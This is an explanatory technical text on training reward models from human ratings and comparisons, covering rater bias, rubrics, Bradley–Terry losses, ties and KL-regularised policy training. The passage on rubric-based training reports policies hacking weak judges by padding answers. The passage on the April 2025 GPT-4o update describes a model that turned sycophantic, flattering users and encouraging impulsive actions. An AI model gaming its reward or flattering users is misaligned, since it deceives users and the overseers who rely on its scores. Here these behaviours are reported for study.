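A score of 4 for complexity or verbosity does not mean an answer is better than one that scores 0. In one example from the guidelines, the question is whether a paragraph contains any religious comments, yes or no. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness and 0 for verbosity, while a full sentence with the same meaning gets 3 for helpfulness.

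Wang and colleagues trained regression reward models on these scores. The final layer produces five numbers instead of one, and training reduces the squared error between each number and the raters' score. Reinforcement learning needs a single reward, so the five numbers are combined in a weighted sum. The last column of the table gives the weights for their 70-billion-parameter model. Suppose the shop's Answer A, which is curt but correct, gets 3, 4, 4, 1 and 0 in the order of the table, and Answer B, which is friendly but makes a false promise, gets 1, 0, 4, 1 and 2. Answer A's reward is then 7.5 and Answer B's is 2.2.

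The weights are somewhat suspect because the team searched for the set that did best on RewardBench, a collection of about 3,000 comparisons for testing reward models, and then reported results on the same benchmark. The effect was probably small, since a larger model lost only about one point when the team used its helpfulness score alone. But the positive weight on complexity also means that an answer in specialist vocabulary scores higher than one in plain words, which a shop is unlikely to want. The attributes also overlap. Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94, so the correctness score adds little to the helpfulness score, whereas verbosity is almost unrelated to helpfulness.

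The 70-billion-parameter model chose the better answer in 88.8% of RewardBench's comparisons. The same base model scored 66.1% after training on the original HelpSteer dataset, which had one annotator per answer. The newer dataset also had better answers and more varied prompts, so the extra annotators don't explain the whole difference.

### Strict and lenient raters

People use rating scales differently, so the worse of two answers can get the higher score. Suppose two of the shop's staff would score Answer A and the polite, correct Answer C as follows on a 1–5 scale.

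| | Answer A | Answer C |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 4 | 5 |
| Strict rater | 2 | 3 |

Both raters prefer C by one point. But if the lenient rater sees only A and the strict rater sees only C, the file contains a 4 for A and a 3 for C. A regression reward model would receive targets of 0.75 and 0.50 and learn to score A, the curt answer, above C.

When the shop picks one of the two raters at random for each answer, this reversal happens one time in four. In a large dataset such errors partly cancel, because A averages 3 and C averages 4. But if strict raters handle all the refund questions and lenient raters handle the rest, the errors don't cancel, and the reward model would score every answer about refunds too low.

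People use a rating scale differently even when they have the same instructions. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), after half an hour of training, two annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5 using a rubric and a reference answer worth 5. They gave the same score 52.2% of the time and differed by more than two points 17.1% of the time. They agreed most often on the worst answers.

Anchored scales give every level a fixed meaning. HelpSteer2 describes each level in words. *Z-Reward* pairs each level of each attribute with 15 to 20 annotated images, so an annotator can look for the examples most like the new image and give it the same score.

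Having several raters per answer also helps, because averaging the scores of three independent raters reduces random error by a factor of about 1.7. Wang and colleagues used at least three raters per answer and added two more when the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. Annotators also scored the two answers to a prompt one after the other, which prevents the reversal in the shop's example. Part of the rise in agreement, though, came from discarding scores that disagreed. The team kept only the three closest sets of scores for each answer, then dropped about 10% of the samples because the remaining raters still differed too much. In total, they removed about half of all annotations, presumably including some that reflected honest differences of opinion.

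Developers can also correct for each rater's habits afterwards. The usual method replaces each score with a z-score, which is the score minus that rater's average, divided by the standard deviation of that rater's scores. *ELQA* (2022) applied this method to 1–5 ratings of answers about English grammar and usage. If both of the shop's raters score both answers, A becomes −1 and C becomes +1 for each rater. The correction needs a reasonable number of scores per rater and assumes that the raters saw similar material. If the strict rater received worse answers, subtracting the average erases a real difference in quality. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) points to another assumption, that every rater deserves equal trust.

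A more elaborate approach estimates the quality of the answers and the severity of the raters together. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) does this for ratings of summaries with a many-facet Rasch model, a tool from educational testing:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{score}=c+1)}{P(\text{score}=c)}=\theta_i-\rho_r-\delta_d-\tau_c$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of summary $i$, $\rho_r$ is the severity of rater $r$, $\delta_d$ is the difficulty of scoring well on attribute $d$, and $\tau_c$ is the difficulty of the step from score $c$ to $c+1$. If a summary has quality 1 and both $\delta_d$ and $\tau_c$ are zero, a lenient rater with severity −1 is about seven times as likely to give the higher of two neighbouring scores as the lower, while a strict rater with severity 1 is equally likely to give either. The model can separate severity from quality only if the raters' assignments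 overlap.

Many raters give only a few scores, so a correction fitted to one rater's scores alone is unreliable. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) fits a straight line from the reward model's output to each rater's scores, then pulls the slope and offset towards the average for all raters. The rater's own estimate gets a weight of $\tau^2/(\tau^2+V)$, where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true values across raters and $V$ is the error variance of the estimate. If a rater's estimated offset is 10 points above average, $\tau^2$ is 25 and $V$ is 75, the weight is 0.25 and the adjusted offset is 2.5 points above average.

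Raj tested this on 1,394 people in the PRISM dataset, who had scored answers from 0 to 100. The typical prediction error was 25.5 points with one line for everybody, 23.7 with a separate line for each person and 23.3 with the pulled lines. Much of the improvement came from learning who scores high and who scores low, and that part appeared even when Raj shuffled the reward model's outputs. The model's accuracy at predicting which of two answers a person would score higher stayed at 68.3% after the correction, because shifting or stretching a person's scale keeps the answers in the same order.

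### An absolute level and a pass mark

One advantage of ratings is that they can show when every available answer is bad. For example, Answer B and the even more generous Answer D could both get a 0 on HelpSteer2's correctness scale.

The shop can also set a pass mark, both for its fine-tuning data and for the answers it drafts for customers. If the reward model predicts a score below the mark for every draft, the shop might hand the customer over to a person. It could also compare average scores across topics and find, for example, that its assistant handles warranty questions worse than returns.

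Developers can turn ratings of two answers into a comparison by preferring the answer with the higher score. Equal scores produce no comparison, and they become common when many answers score near the top of the scale. HelpSteer2's average coherence score is 3.64 out of 4, which leaves little room to distinguish a good answer from an excellent one. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that rubric scores can't be recovered from a comparison, because a comparison doesn't identify which criteria either answer met.

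### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric replaces one broad judgement with several narrow ones. For each prompt, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria from a reference answer and label their importance. An LLM judge, a language model used in place of a human rater, then decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

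$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_j$ is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one and 0.3 for an optional one. A rubric for the day-20 customer might look like this.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the refund | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
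| States the 14-day limit | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Is polite | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Reward | | 0.85 | 0.15 | 1.00 |

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning on such rewards and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model scored 23.9% when trained on the judge's direct 1–10 ratings, 31.7% when the judge could also see a reference answer, and 35.9% with a rubric generated from the reference answer. Access to a good answer could therefore account for about two-thirds of the improvement from 23.9% to 35.9%. However, a rubric generated without a reference answer also raised the score, to 32.0%.

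In the best method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single 1–10 score instead of using the formula. The reward was therefore still a rating, made with better instructions. HealthBench also grades answers by rubric, which may favour models trained that way, but there was also a smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

Rubrics are most useful where no program can check the answer. They can also supplement such a check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise bad reasoning behind a correct mathematical result.

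Adding up points can hide important differences between answers. If the shop weighted its three criteria equally, a rude but correct refusal would earn two-thirds, and so would a polite answer that states the limit and then grants the refund. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, instead treat the pattern of passes and failures as evidence about one underlying quality, as an examiner might with questions of varying difficulty. This raised the average score on four benchmarks by 1.7 points over ordinary summing. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), criteria with equal weights may still have unequal influence when the judge returns probabilities. If meeting one criterion moves the judge's probability from 0.1 to 0.9 and meeting another moves it from 0.4 to 0.6, the policy gains four times as much from the first.

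The policy can also learn to exploit the judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science rubrics with either a weak or a strong judge, and had three leading models check the results. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria on which the policy had just started to earn credit. With the weak judge, the share of this credit that all three checkers rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. A typical error was giving full credit to an answer that met half of a two-part criterion, which is a reason to keep "refuses the refund" and "states the limit" as separate criteria.

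A strong judge does not make up for an incomplete rubric. Even after training with the better judge, strong models preferred the trained policy when they graded with the rubric but the original when they graded without it. The trained policy's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most of the criteria rewarded including some piece of content, so the policy could raise its score by saying more.

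### Learning to score from comparisons

A generative reward model writes a short critique and then a verdict. If the verdict is a score for one answer, the model is called pointwise. Pointwise models fit easily into reinforcement learning, which needs a reward for each answer. Many generative reward models instead pick the better of two answers. Ranking eight answers that way takes up to 28 comparisons, whereas a pointwise model needs only eight scores. Human scores are expensive to collect at scale, but large sets of comparisons already exist, so two recent methods train pointwise models on comparisons alone.

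In *PaTaRM* (2025), Jian, Ruan and colleagues have the model score the chosen and the rejected answer several times each, seeing only one answer at a time. The model combines a fixed set of criteria with some that it writes for each prompt. A judgement of the chosen answer is rewarded if its score is above the rejected answer's average, and a judgement of the rejected answer is rewarded if its score is below the chosen answer's average. Suppose the chosen answer gets 7, 5, 8 and 4 (average 6) and the rejected answer gets 6, 4, 5 and 5 (average 5). The judgements that gave the chosen answer 7 and 8 are rewarded, as are those that gave the rejected answer 4, 5 and 5. The reward is slightly larger when the margin is above two points. Reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded judgements more likely.

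*IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same rule, with rewards of +1 and −1, and requires a wider margin when annotators had marked the chosen answer as much better. The paper also tested a reward proportional to how strongly the scores favoured the chosen answer, but that version collapsed because the model kept pushing the scores further apart after it had ranked the answers correctly.

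The table gives accuracy at picking the better answer on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model detects subtle errors and ignores style. The conventional model outputs a score without a critique and was trained on the same comparisons as PaTaRM. IRPM was trained on a different set of about 21,000 comparisons.

| Reward model | RewardBench, 8B | RM-Bench, 8B | RewardBench, 14B | RM-Bench, 14B |
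|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 before this training | 78.1% | 71.0% | 81.9% | 73.2% |
| Conventional model | 86.3% | 70.3% | 89.9% | 70.9% |
| PaTaRM | 84.3% | 78.7% | 87.2% | 80.3% |
| IRPM | 85.7% | 77.9% | 86.3% | 80.3% |

The conventional model scores higher on RewardBench, but the generative models score much higher on RM-Bench. Jian and colleagues also used each reward model to pick the best of eight answers. When a small model wrote the answers, PaTaRM's picks beat a fixed opponent 20.0% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the conventional 8-billion-parameter model's picks. When the stronger GPT-4o-mini wrote them, the two reward models performed almost equally well. Training a 7-billion-parameter base model with PaTaRM as the reward raised its instruction-following score on IFEval from 40.1% to 49.2%. Training it with a widely used conventional reward model raised the score to 46.7%.

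IRPM's 32-billion-parameter version averaged 77.2% over four benchmarks. Song and colleagues raised this to 81.4% by averaging eight scores per answer, close to the 81.8% of the best model that compares answers directly. Averaging helps partly because whole-number scores often tie, and using eight samples reduced ties from 8.2% of pairs to 0.5%. The team also trained a squared-error model on the same data, which averaged 68.9% on two of the benchmarks, against 77.1% for IRPM. Because the data consisted of comparisons, this result is weak evidence about regression on real human ratings.

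Scoring answers one at a time also saved computing time. IRPM took 22 hours longer to train than RM-R1, a reward model that judges pairs, but reinforcement learning with IRPM took 61 fewer hours.

Like other models trained on comparisons, neither model recovers the absolute level that human ratings provide. A team that wanted a pass mark of 7 would still need some human ratings to find out what human rating a 7 from the model corresponds to.

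### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's main model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

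The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of user feedback and of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes the clicks probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that isolates the effect of the clicks.

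In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), Lambert infers that OpenAI had trained a reward model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which would mean the model learned from single answers rather than pairs. He finds it easy to see why a frustrated user clicks thumbs down, but wonders who regularly clicks thumbs up. He also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. The corrections for strict and lenient raters would not remove this bias, because they adjust for differences between raters and many raters share a liking for being agreed with.

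OpenAI's checks before the launch mostly looked good. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed datasets, found no serious problem, but none of those used to approve launches measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs up and thumbs down, the same kind of signal that the model had been trained on. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but their concern was tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI chose to launch on the favourable results despite the testers' unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

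By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and on Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the fuller account, it promised sycophancy tests before each launch and an optional early trial for users who want to give feedback. It also committed to blocking a launch if testers judge that the model has behaviour or personality problems, even when the A/B results are good.

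## How comparisons train a reward model

Strict and lenient raters can still agree on which of two answers is better, which is a good reason to collect comparisons. To use comparisons in reinforcement learning, developers have to infer scores from the raters' choices.

### The Bradley–Terry loss

The standard method is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and that analysts also use to rank sports teams. Each competitor has a strength $u$, and its chance of winning is its share of the two strengths combined. A competitor with strength 3 therefore beats one with strength 1 three times in four. A reward model outputs the logarithm of the strength, $r=\log u$. Replacing $u$ with $e^{r}$ and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r(A)}$ gives

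$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{u(A)}{u(A)+u(B)}=\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}=\sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big)$$

Here $A\succ B$ means that a labeller prefers A, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising

$$L_{\text{BT}}(\theta)=-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

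where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one.

Suppose the reward model scores the shop's Answer A, the curt but correct refusal, at 1.2 and Answer B, the friendly false promise, at 0.2. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that a labeller will prefer A with probability 0.73. If the labeller does, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the preference is recorded backwards, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. The update raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected one's in proportion to one minus the predicted probability of the recorded choice. That factor is 0.27 for the correct label and 0.73 for the reversed one, so a labelling mistake has the largest effect on pairs that the model already ranks correctly.

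If every labeller prefers A, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows. If 73 in 100 prefer A, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 1. The gap therefore measures how reliably people choose one answer over the other, not quite how much better it is. For example, nearly everyone would prefer a refusal without a spelling mistake to the same refusal with one, so the model would learn a large gap between them even though the flaw is small.

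Using the formula to score answers is harder to justify than using it to rank teams, because an answer in a reward-modelling dataset typically appears in just one comparison, far too few to estimate a separate strength for it. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast this with Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. There, 130 models were compared more than 1.7 million times, with each model appearing in over 26,000 comparisons on average. The method still works for answers because the reward model calculates scores from features of the text, so a comparison of two answers about a headset refund can also change the score of an answer about keyboards. If the score is a weighted sum of these features, as Liu and colleagues explain in their statistical survey, the loss becomes ordinary logistic regression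 on the difference between the two answers' features.

### No zero point

Adding 10 to both scores gives Answer A 11.2 and Answer B 10.2. The difference is still 1, so the predicted probability is still 0.73 and the loss is still 0.31. No number of comparisons can distinguish the two sets of scores, so the InstructGPT paper uses demonstrations to set the zero point.

The constant can also differ between prompts. If labellers only compare answers to the same prompt, adding 10 to the score of every headset answer and subtracting 4 from the score of every keyboard answer leaves every loss unchanged. So a headset answer with a score of 3 may be better or worse than a keyboard answer with a score of 5. The network's shared features produce some offset between the two prompts, but the labellers' comparisons provide no evidence about it.

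Such scores can still be useful as absolute measures, but developers have to check this against other data. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta asked three annotators to score answers on a seven-point scale and found that its reward models, trained on comparisons, agreed well with them overall. Meta also treated any answer with a safety score below 0.15 as potentially unsafe. It chose that threshold using a test set, on which 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe and 55% of the unsafe answers fell below it.

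Comparing answers to different prompts would supply the missing evidence. Sun and colleagues tried this with 40,000 comparisons, and the resulting reward models picked better answers than those trained on same-prompt pairs. The benefit was largest when the two answers to each prompt were similar in quality, because random pairing across prompts produced clearer contrasts. However, the labels came from an existing reward model, which can score any answer to any prompt. A person may struggle to judge whether a reply about a headset refund is better than a poem.

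### Rankings and correlated pairs

Labellers can also rank several answers at once. A ranking of Answer C over Answer A over Answer B becomes three comparisons: C over A, C over B and A over B. If C scores 2.0, and A and B score 1.2 and 0.2 as before, the three losses are 0.37, 0.15 and 0.31. The ranking's loss is their average, 0.28.

These comparisons are not independent, because one person made them all in one sitting and the second follows from the other two. InstructGPT's rankings gave 6 to 36 such pairs per prompt. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from all prompts together and treated them as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs, so one pass could train the model on the same text eight times.

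The team solved this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together in one batch and averaging their losses:

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{(c,r)}\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

Here $K$ is the number of answers and the sum runs over all $\binom{K}{2}$ pairs. Each answer now contributes to one update, and the reward model predicted held-out comparisons much better. Averaging also stops a nine-answer ranking from counting six times as much as a four-answer one. The method also saves computing time because the model processes each answer once and reuses its score in every pair that includes it.

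Meta used short rankings for its next generation of models. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators sometimes edited the chosen answer to improve it, which produced a ranking with the edited answer first, the chosen answer second and the rejected answer last. Meta put each prompt and its two or three answers, in random order, into a single training row, which made training more efficient without reducing accuracy.

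### Strength of preference

Many labellers also record how much better the chosen answer is. The basic loss ignores this, and developers have tried several ways to put it back. The margin loss, from *Llama 2*, demands a larger gap for a stronger preference:

$$L_{\text{margin}}=-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)-m\big)$$

In one version, $m$ is 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, which adds comparisons to the HelpSteer2 ratings, moved the $m$ outside the logarithm:

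$$L_{\text{scaled}}=-m\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

With this scaled loss, a pair labelled 3 has the same effect as three copies of a pair labelled 1, and the loss makes no assumption about how large the gap should be. A soft label instead turns the strength into a target probability $p$:

$$L_{\text{soft}}=-p\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)-(1-p)\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_r)-r_\theta(x,y_c)\big)$$

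The table applies each loss to Answers A and B, which have a gap of 1. The push is how strongly the update widens that gap.

| Loss | "Slightly better": loss | "Slightly better": push | "Much better": loss | "Much better": push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Margin ($m$ = 1 or 3) | 0.69 | 0.50 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| Scaled ($m$ = 1 or 3) | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Soft label ($p$ = 0.75 or 0.95) | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.22 |

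The soft label sets a target for the gap between the two answers' scores. For "slightly better", the target is 1.1, and the current gap is almost that large. If the gap exceeds the target, training with the soft label narrows it, while the other three losses keep widening it.

The extra information may matter less in large datasets. As Meta collected more comparisons, the margin's benefit shrank, and the company dropped it for Llama 3.

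Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that developers pick these margins, multipliers and probabilities by intuition and must choose them again whenever the labelling scale changes. Their alternative is ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. It divides the possible gaps $d=r(A)-r(B)$ into intervals, one for each label. With cutoffs at $\pm\zeta_1$ and $\pm\zeta_2$, the probabilities are

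$$\begin{aligned}P(\text{tie})&=\sigma(\zeta_1-d)-\sigma(-\zeta_1-d)\\P(\text{A slightly better})&=\sigma(\zeta_2-d)-\sigma(\zeta_1-d)\\P(\text{A much better})&=1-\sigma(\zeta_2-d)\end{aligned}$$

and the labels in favour of B follow the same pattern. If the cutoffs are 0.7 and 2, a gap of 1 gives a 27% chance of a tie, 31% of "A slightly better", 27% of "A much better" and 15% of a preference for B. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded label.

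Training finds the cutoffs along with the scores. If annotators call almost everything "much better", the cutoff for that label moves down instead of the scores moving apart. Afsharrad and colleagues tested this by moving labels one level along the scale, and accuracy hardly changed even when they moved every label. They had to penalise large cutoffs because otherwise, once the model has placed every pair in the right interval, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all the scores and cutoffs together. The version with symmetric cutoffs came first in seven of their twelve benchmark comparisons with other losses.

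People also reveal the strength of a preference without stating it. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses signals such as response time, assuming that people choose faster when one answer is clearly better. In simulations, this improved predictions of people's choices, although the advantage shrank as response times became noisier.

### Ties

The basic loss does not account for ties, so developers often delete tied pairs. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), for instance, removes every pair whose two answers have equal scores. Wang and colleagues gave annotators no option to declare a tie, so that they would look harder for small differences. Averaging the judgements still produced ties. If two annotators found the first answer slightly better and a third found the second slightly better, the average rounded to zero. The team excluded such pairs, 22% of its samples, as too uncertain to train on.

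Some of that uncertainty is informative, because under the Bradley–Terry model a two-to-one split is expected when two answers are similar in quality. A dataset without such pairs makes people look more unanimous than they are, so the reward model will tend to learn score gaps that are too large.

Giving a tie a soft label of 0.5 keeps it in the training data. The loss is then lowest when the two scores are equal, and at a gap of 1 the update narrows the gap with a strength of 0.23. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, show that this is sound when the labels average out to the share of people who prefer the first answer. If that share is 80%, annotators could answer "better" 60% of the time and "same" 40% of the time, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. But if cautious annotators always answered "same", the model would learn that the answers were equally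 good. The team therefore suggests giving annotators numerical definitions, such as "slightly better" meaning that 75% of people would prefer the answer. In its experiments, replacing some decisive comparisons with ties improved the reward model.

Statisticians have also extended the Bradley–Terry model to predict ties directly, and *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses two such extensions to rank language models. The Rao–Kupper model is the same as the ordinal model above with only the inner pair of cutoffs. The Davidson model gives ties a weight $\nu$ of their own:

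$$P(\text{tie})=\frac{\nu}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+\nu}$$

With $\nu=1$, two equally good answers tie a third of the time, and answers with a gap of 4 tie 12% of the time.

### How the reward enters policy training

The objective for policy training combines the reward with the penalty for moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

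The first term is the average reward of the policy's own answers. The second term is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, multiplied by a constant $\beta$. Suppose the reference model gives the day-20 customer Answer A 20% of the time and Answer B 80% of the time. Answer A has a reward of 1.2, Answer B has a reward of 0.2, and $\beta$ is 0.5.

| Policy's probability of Answer A | Average reward | KL divergence | Reward minus penalty |
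|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (same as reference) | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.61 | 0.40 |

The best policy gives Answer A about 65% of the time, because beyond that point the penalty would grow faster than the reward. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the best policy would almost always give Answer A. Meta used much smaller values for Llama 2, 0.01 for the smaller models and 0.005 for the larger ones, but the right value depends on the scale of the rewards.

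The missing zero point doesn't affect which policy is best. Adding 10 to every reward just adds 10 to every figure in the last column, and the best policy also stays the same if the constant differs between prompts. The size of the gaps between rewards does matter, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\beta$. A margin loss that spreads the scores further apart therefore also weakens the penalty. Meta standardised its reward scores before this step to keep them in balance with the penalty.

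For most Llama 2 versions, Meta improved the policy by rejection sampling, keeping the answer with the highest reward for each prompt. For the last version, Meta used rejection sampling and then proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy.

### Why on-policy comparisons matter

A reward model is most reliable on answers like those it was trained on, but training the policy changes the answers it has to score. Suppose all the shop's comparisons involve two-sentence replies, and the slightly longer reply won in most of them. The reward model may then give a very high score to a ten-paragraph refusal, although no labeller has seen one. Once the policy starts writing long refusals, that mistaken score will reinforce them.

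*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that if the reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, even unlimited comparisons of the starting policy's answers may not lead to the best policy. Training finds the scores that best fit those answers, but different scores may be a better fit for the policy's later answers. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by bounding the resulting error. More comparisons can reduce the part of the bound that comes from a poor fit to the training data, while comparisons of answers closer to the policy's own reduce the part that comes from the mismatch between those answers and the training data.

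Developers therefore collect comparisons in rounds. While developing Llama 2, Meta collected new comparisons every week and used them to train better reward models and five successive versions of the policy. It also drew answers from both the new and the previous version for the next round of labelling, which let it compare the two at no extra cost. Lambert notes that "on-policy" is used more loosely here than in reinforcement learning, where it refers to the latest version of the policy. For comparisons, answers from a recent version or a closely related model are usually good enough.

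Comparisons of a model's own answers are not always the best training data. Meta kept public comparisons of other models' answers in its training mixture because they did no harm and might make the reward model harder to exploit. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) found that training a small model, Phi-2, on comparisons of its own answers made it worse, and argues that the quality and diversity of the answers also matter. That experiment used DPO, which has no separate reward model, so the result may not fully apply to reward model training.

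### When one score can't explain the choices

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each answer has a single score and that these scores determine the odds of people preferring one answer to another. The odds must therefore be consistent across pairs. If people prefer one answer to a second at odds of 3 to 1, and the second to a third at 2 to 1, they must prefer the first to the third at 6 to 1.

Groups of people can easily break this rule. For example, three raters might rank three correct refusals, one brief, one detailed and one warm, as follows.

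| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brief | Detailed | Warm |
| 2 | Detailed | Warm | Brief |
| 3 | Warm | Brief | Detailed |

Two of the three raters prefer the brief answer to the detailed one, two prefer the detailed answer to the warm one, and two prefer the warm answer to the brief one. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because each answer would have to score higher than the next, and the last higher than the first. The model fits the data best by giving all three answers the same score, which predicts a 50% split on every pair, when 67% of raters prefer one answer in each pair. Each rater's ranking is consistent, and the cycle appears only when the shop pools the data.

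Disagreement among raters causes errors even without a cycle. Suppose half the raters care a great deal about accuracy and would score three answers 4, 2 and 0, while the other half have no preference and choose at random. Across all raters, the first answer beats the second 69% of the time, as does the second against the third. From these figures, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the first will beat the third 83% of the time, but the true figure is 74%.

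A reward model can fit the data well and still serve some people badly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that one user may like a detailed answer that another finds too wordy. If 60% of the shop's customers prefer detailed refusals and 40% prefer brief ones, the reward model scores the detailed refusal 0.41 higher, just as it would if every customer chose the detailed one 60% of the time. A policy trained with a small penalty would then give nearly everybody the detailed version. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that high accuracy on held-out comparisons can hide systematic failure for a minority of raters.

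How much this matters depends on who does the labelling. Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for contractors whose choices were in the training data. The small drop suggests that the contractors had similar tastes, but they had all passed the same screening test, so the result is weak evidence about customers in general.

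### What the model learns when the assumption is wrong

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what the loss recovers when no set of scores fits. Let $\omega(y\succ y'\mid x)$ be the true probability that $y$ wins when labellers compare it with $y'$. They show that, apart from a constant and a scaling factor, the Bradley–Terry loss equals

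$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,\{y,y'\})}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\omega(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\|\,\sigma(r_\theta(x,y)-r_\theta(x,y'))\big)\Big]$$

where the average is over the pairs in the dataset. Training therefore finds the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones, and pairs that appear more often count for more. In the example with the indifferent raters, the fitted scores would depend on how often the shop compared the first answer with the third. A wrong model thus makes the choice of pairs part of the result, which is another reason to compare the kinds of answers that the policy writes.

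They tested this on artificial data with 16 items. One dataset followed the Bradley–Terry model. The other did not, but its best-fitting scores were the same. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached the same values on both datasets. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the first dataset, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 on the second. More comparisons bring the learned scores closer to the best fit but cannot remove the error that remains.

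The paper also gives a condition under which the assumption holds. Suppose that, for each prompt, the chosen answer comes from one distribution, $p_+$, and the rejected answer comes independently from another, $p_-$. Then the comparisons fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with scores

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}$$

An answer that makes up 6% of the chosen answers and 2% of the rejected ones scores ln(6/2), or about 1.1. So if developers take every chosen answer from a strong model and every rejected one from a weak model, the reward model will fit the data perfectly, but its score will measure how typical an answer is of the strong model, including habits of style that nobody prefers.

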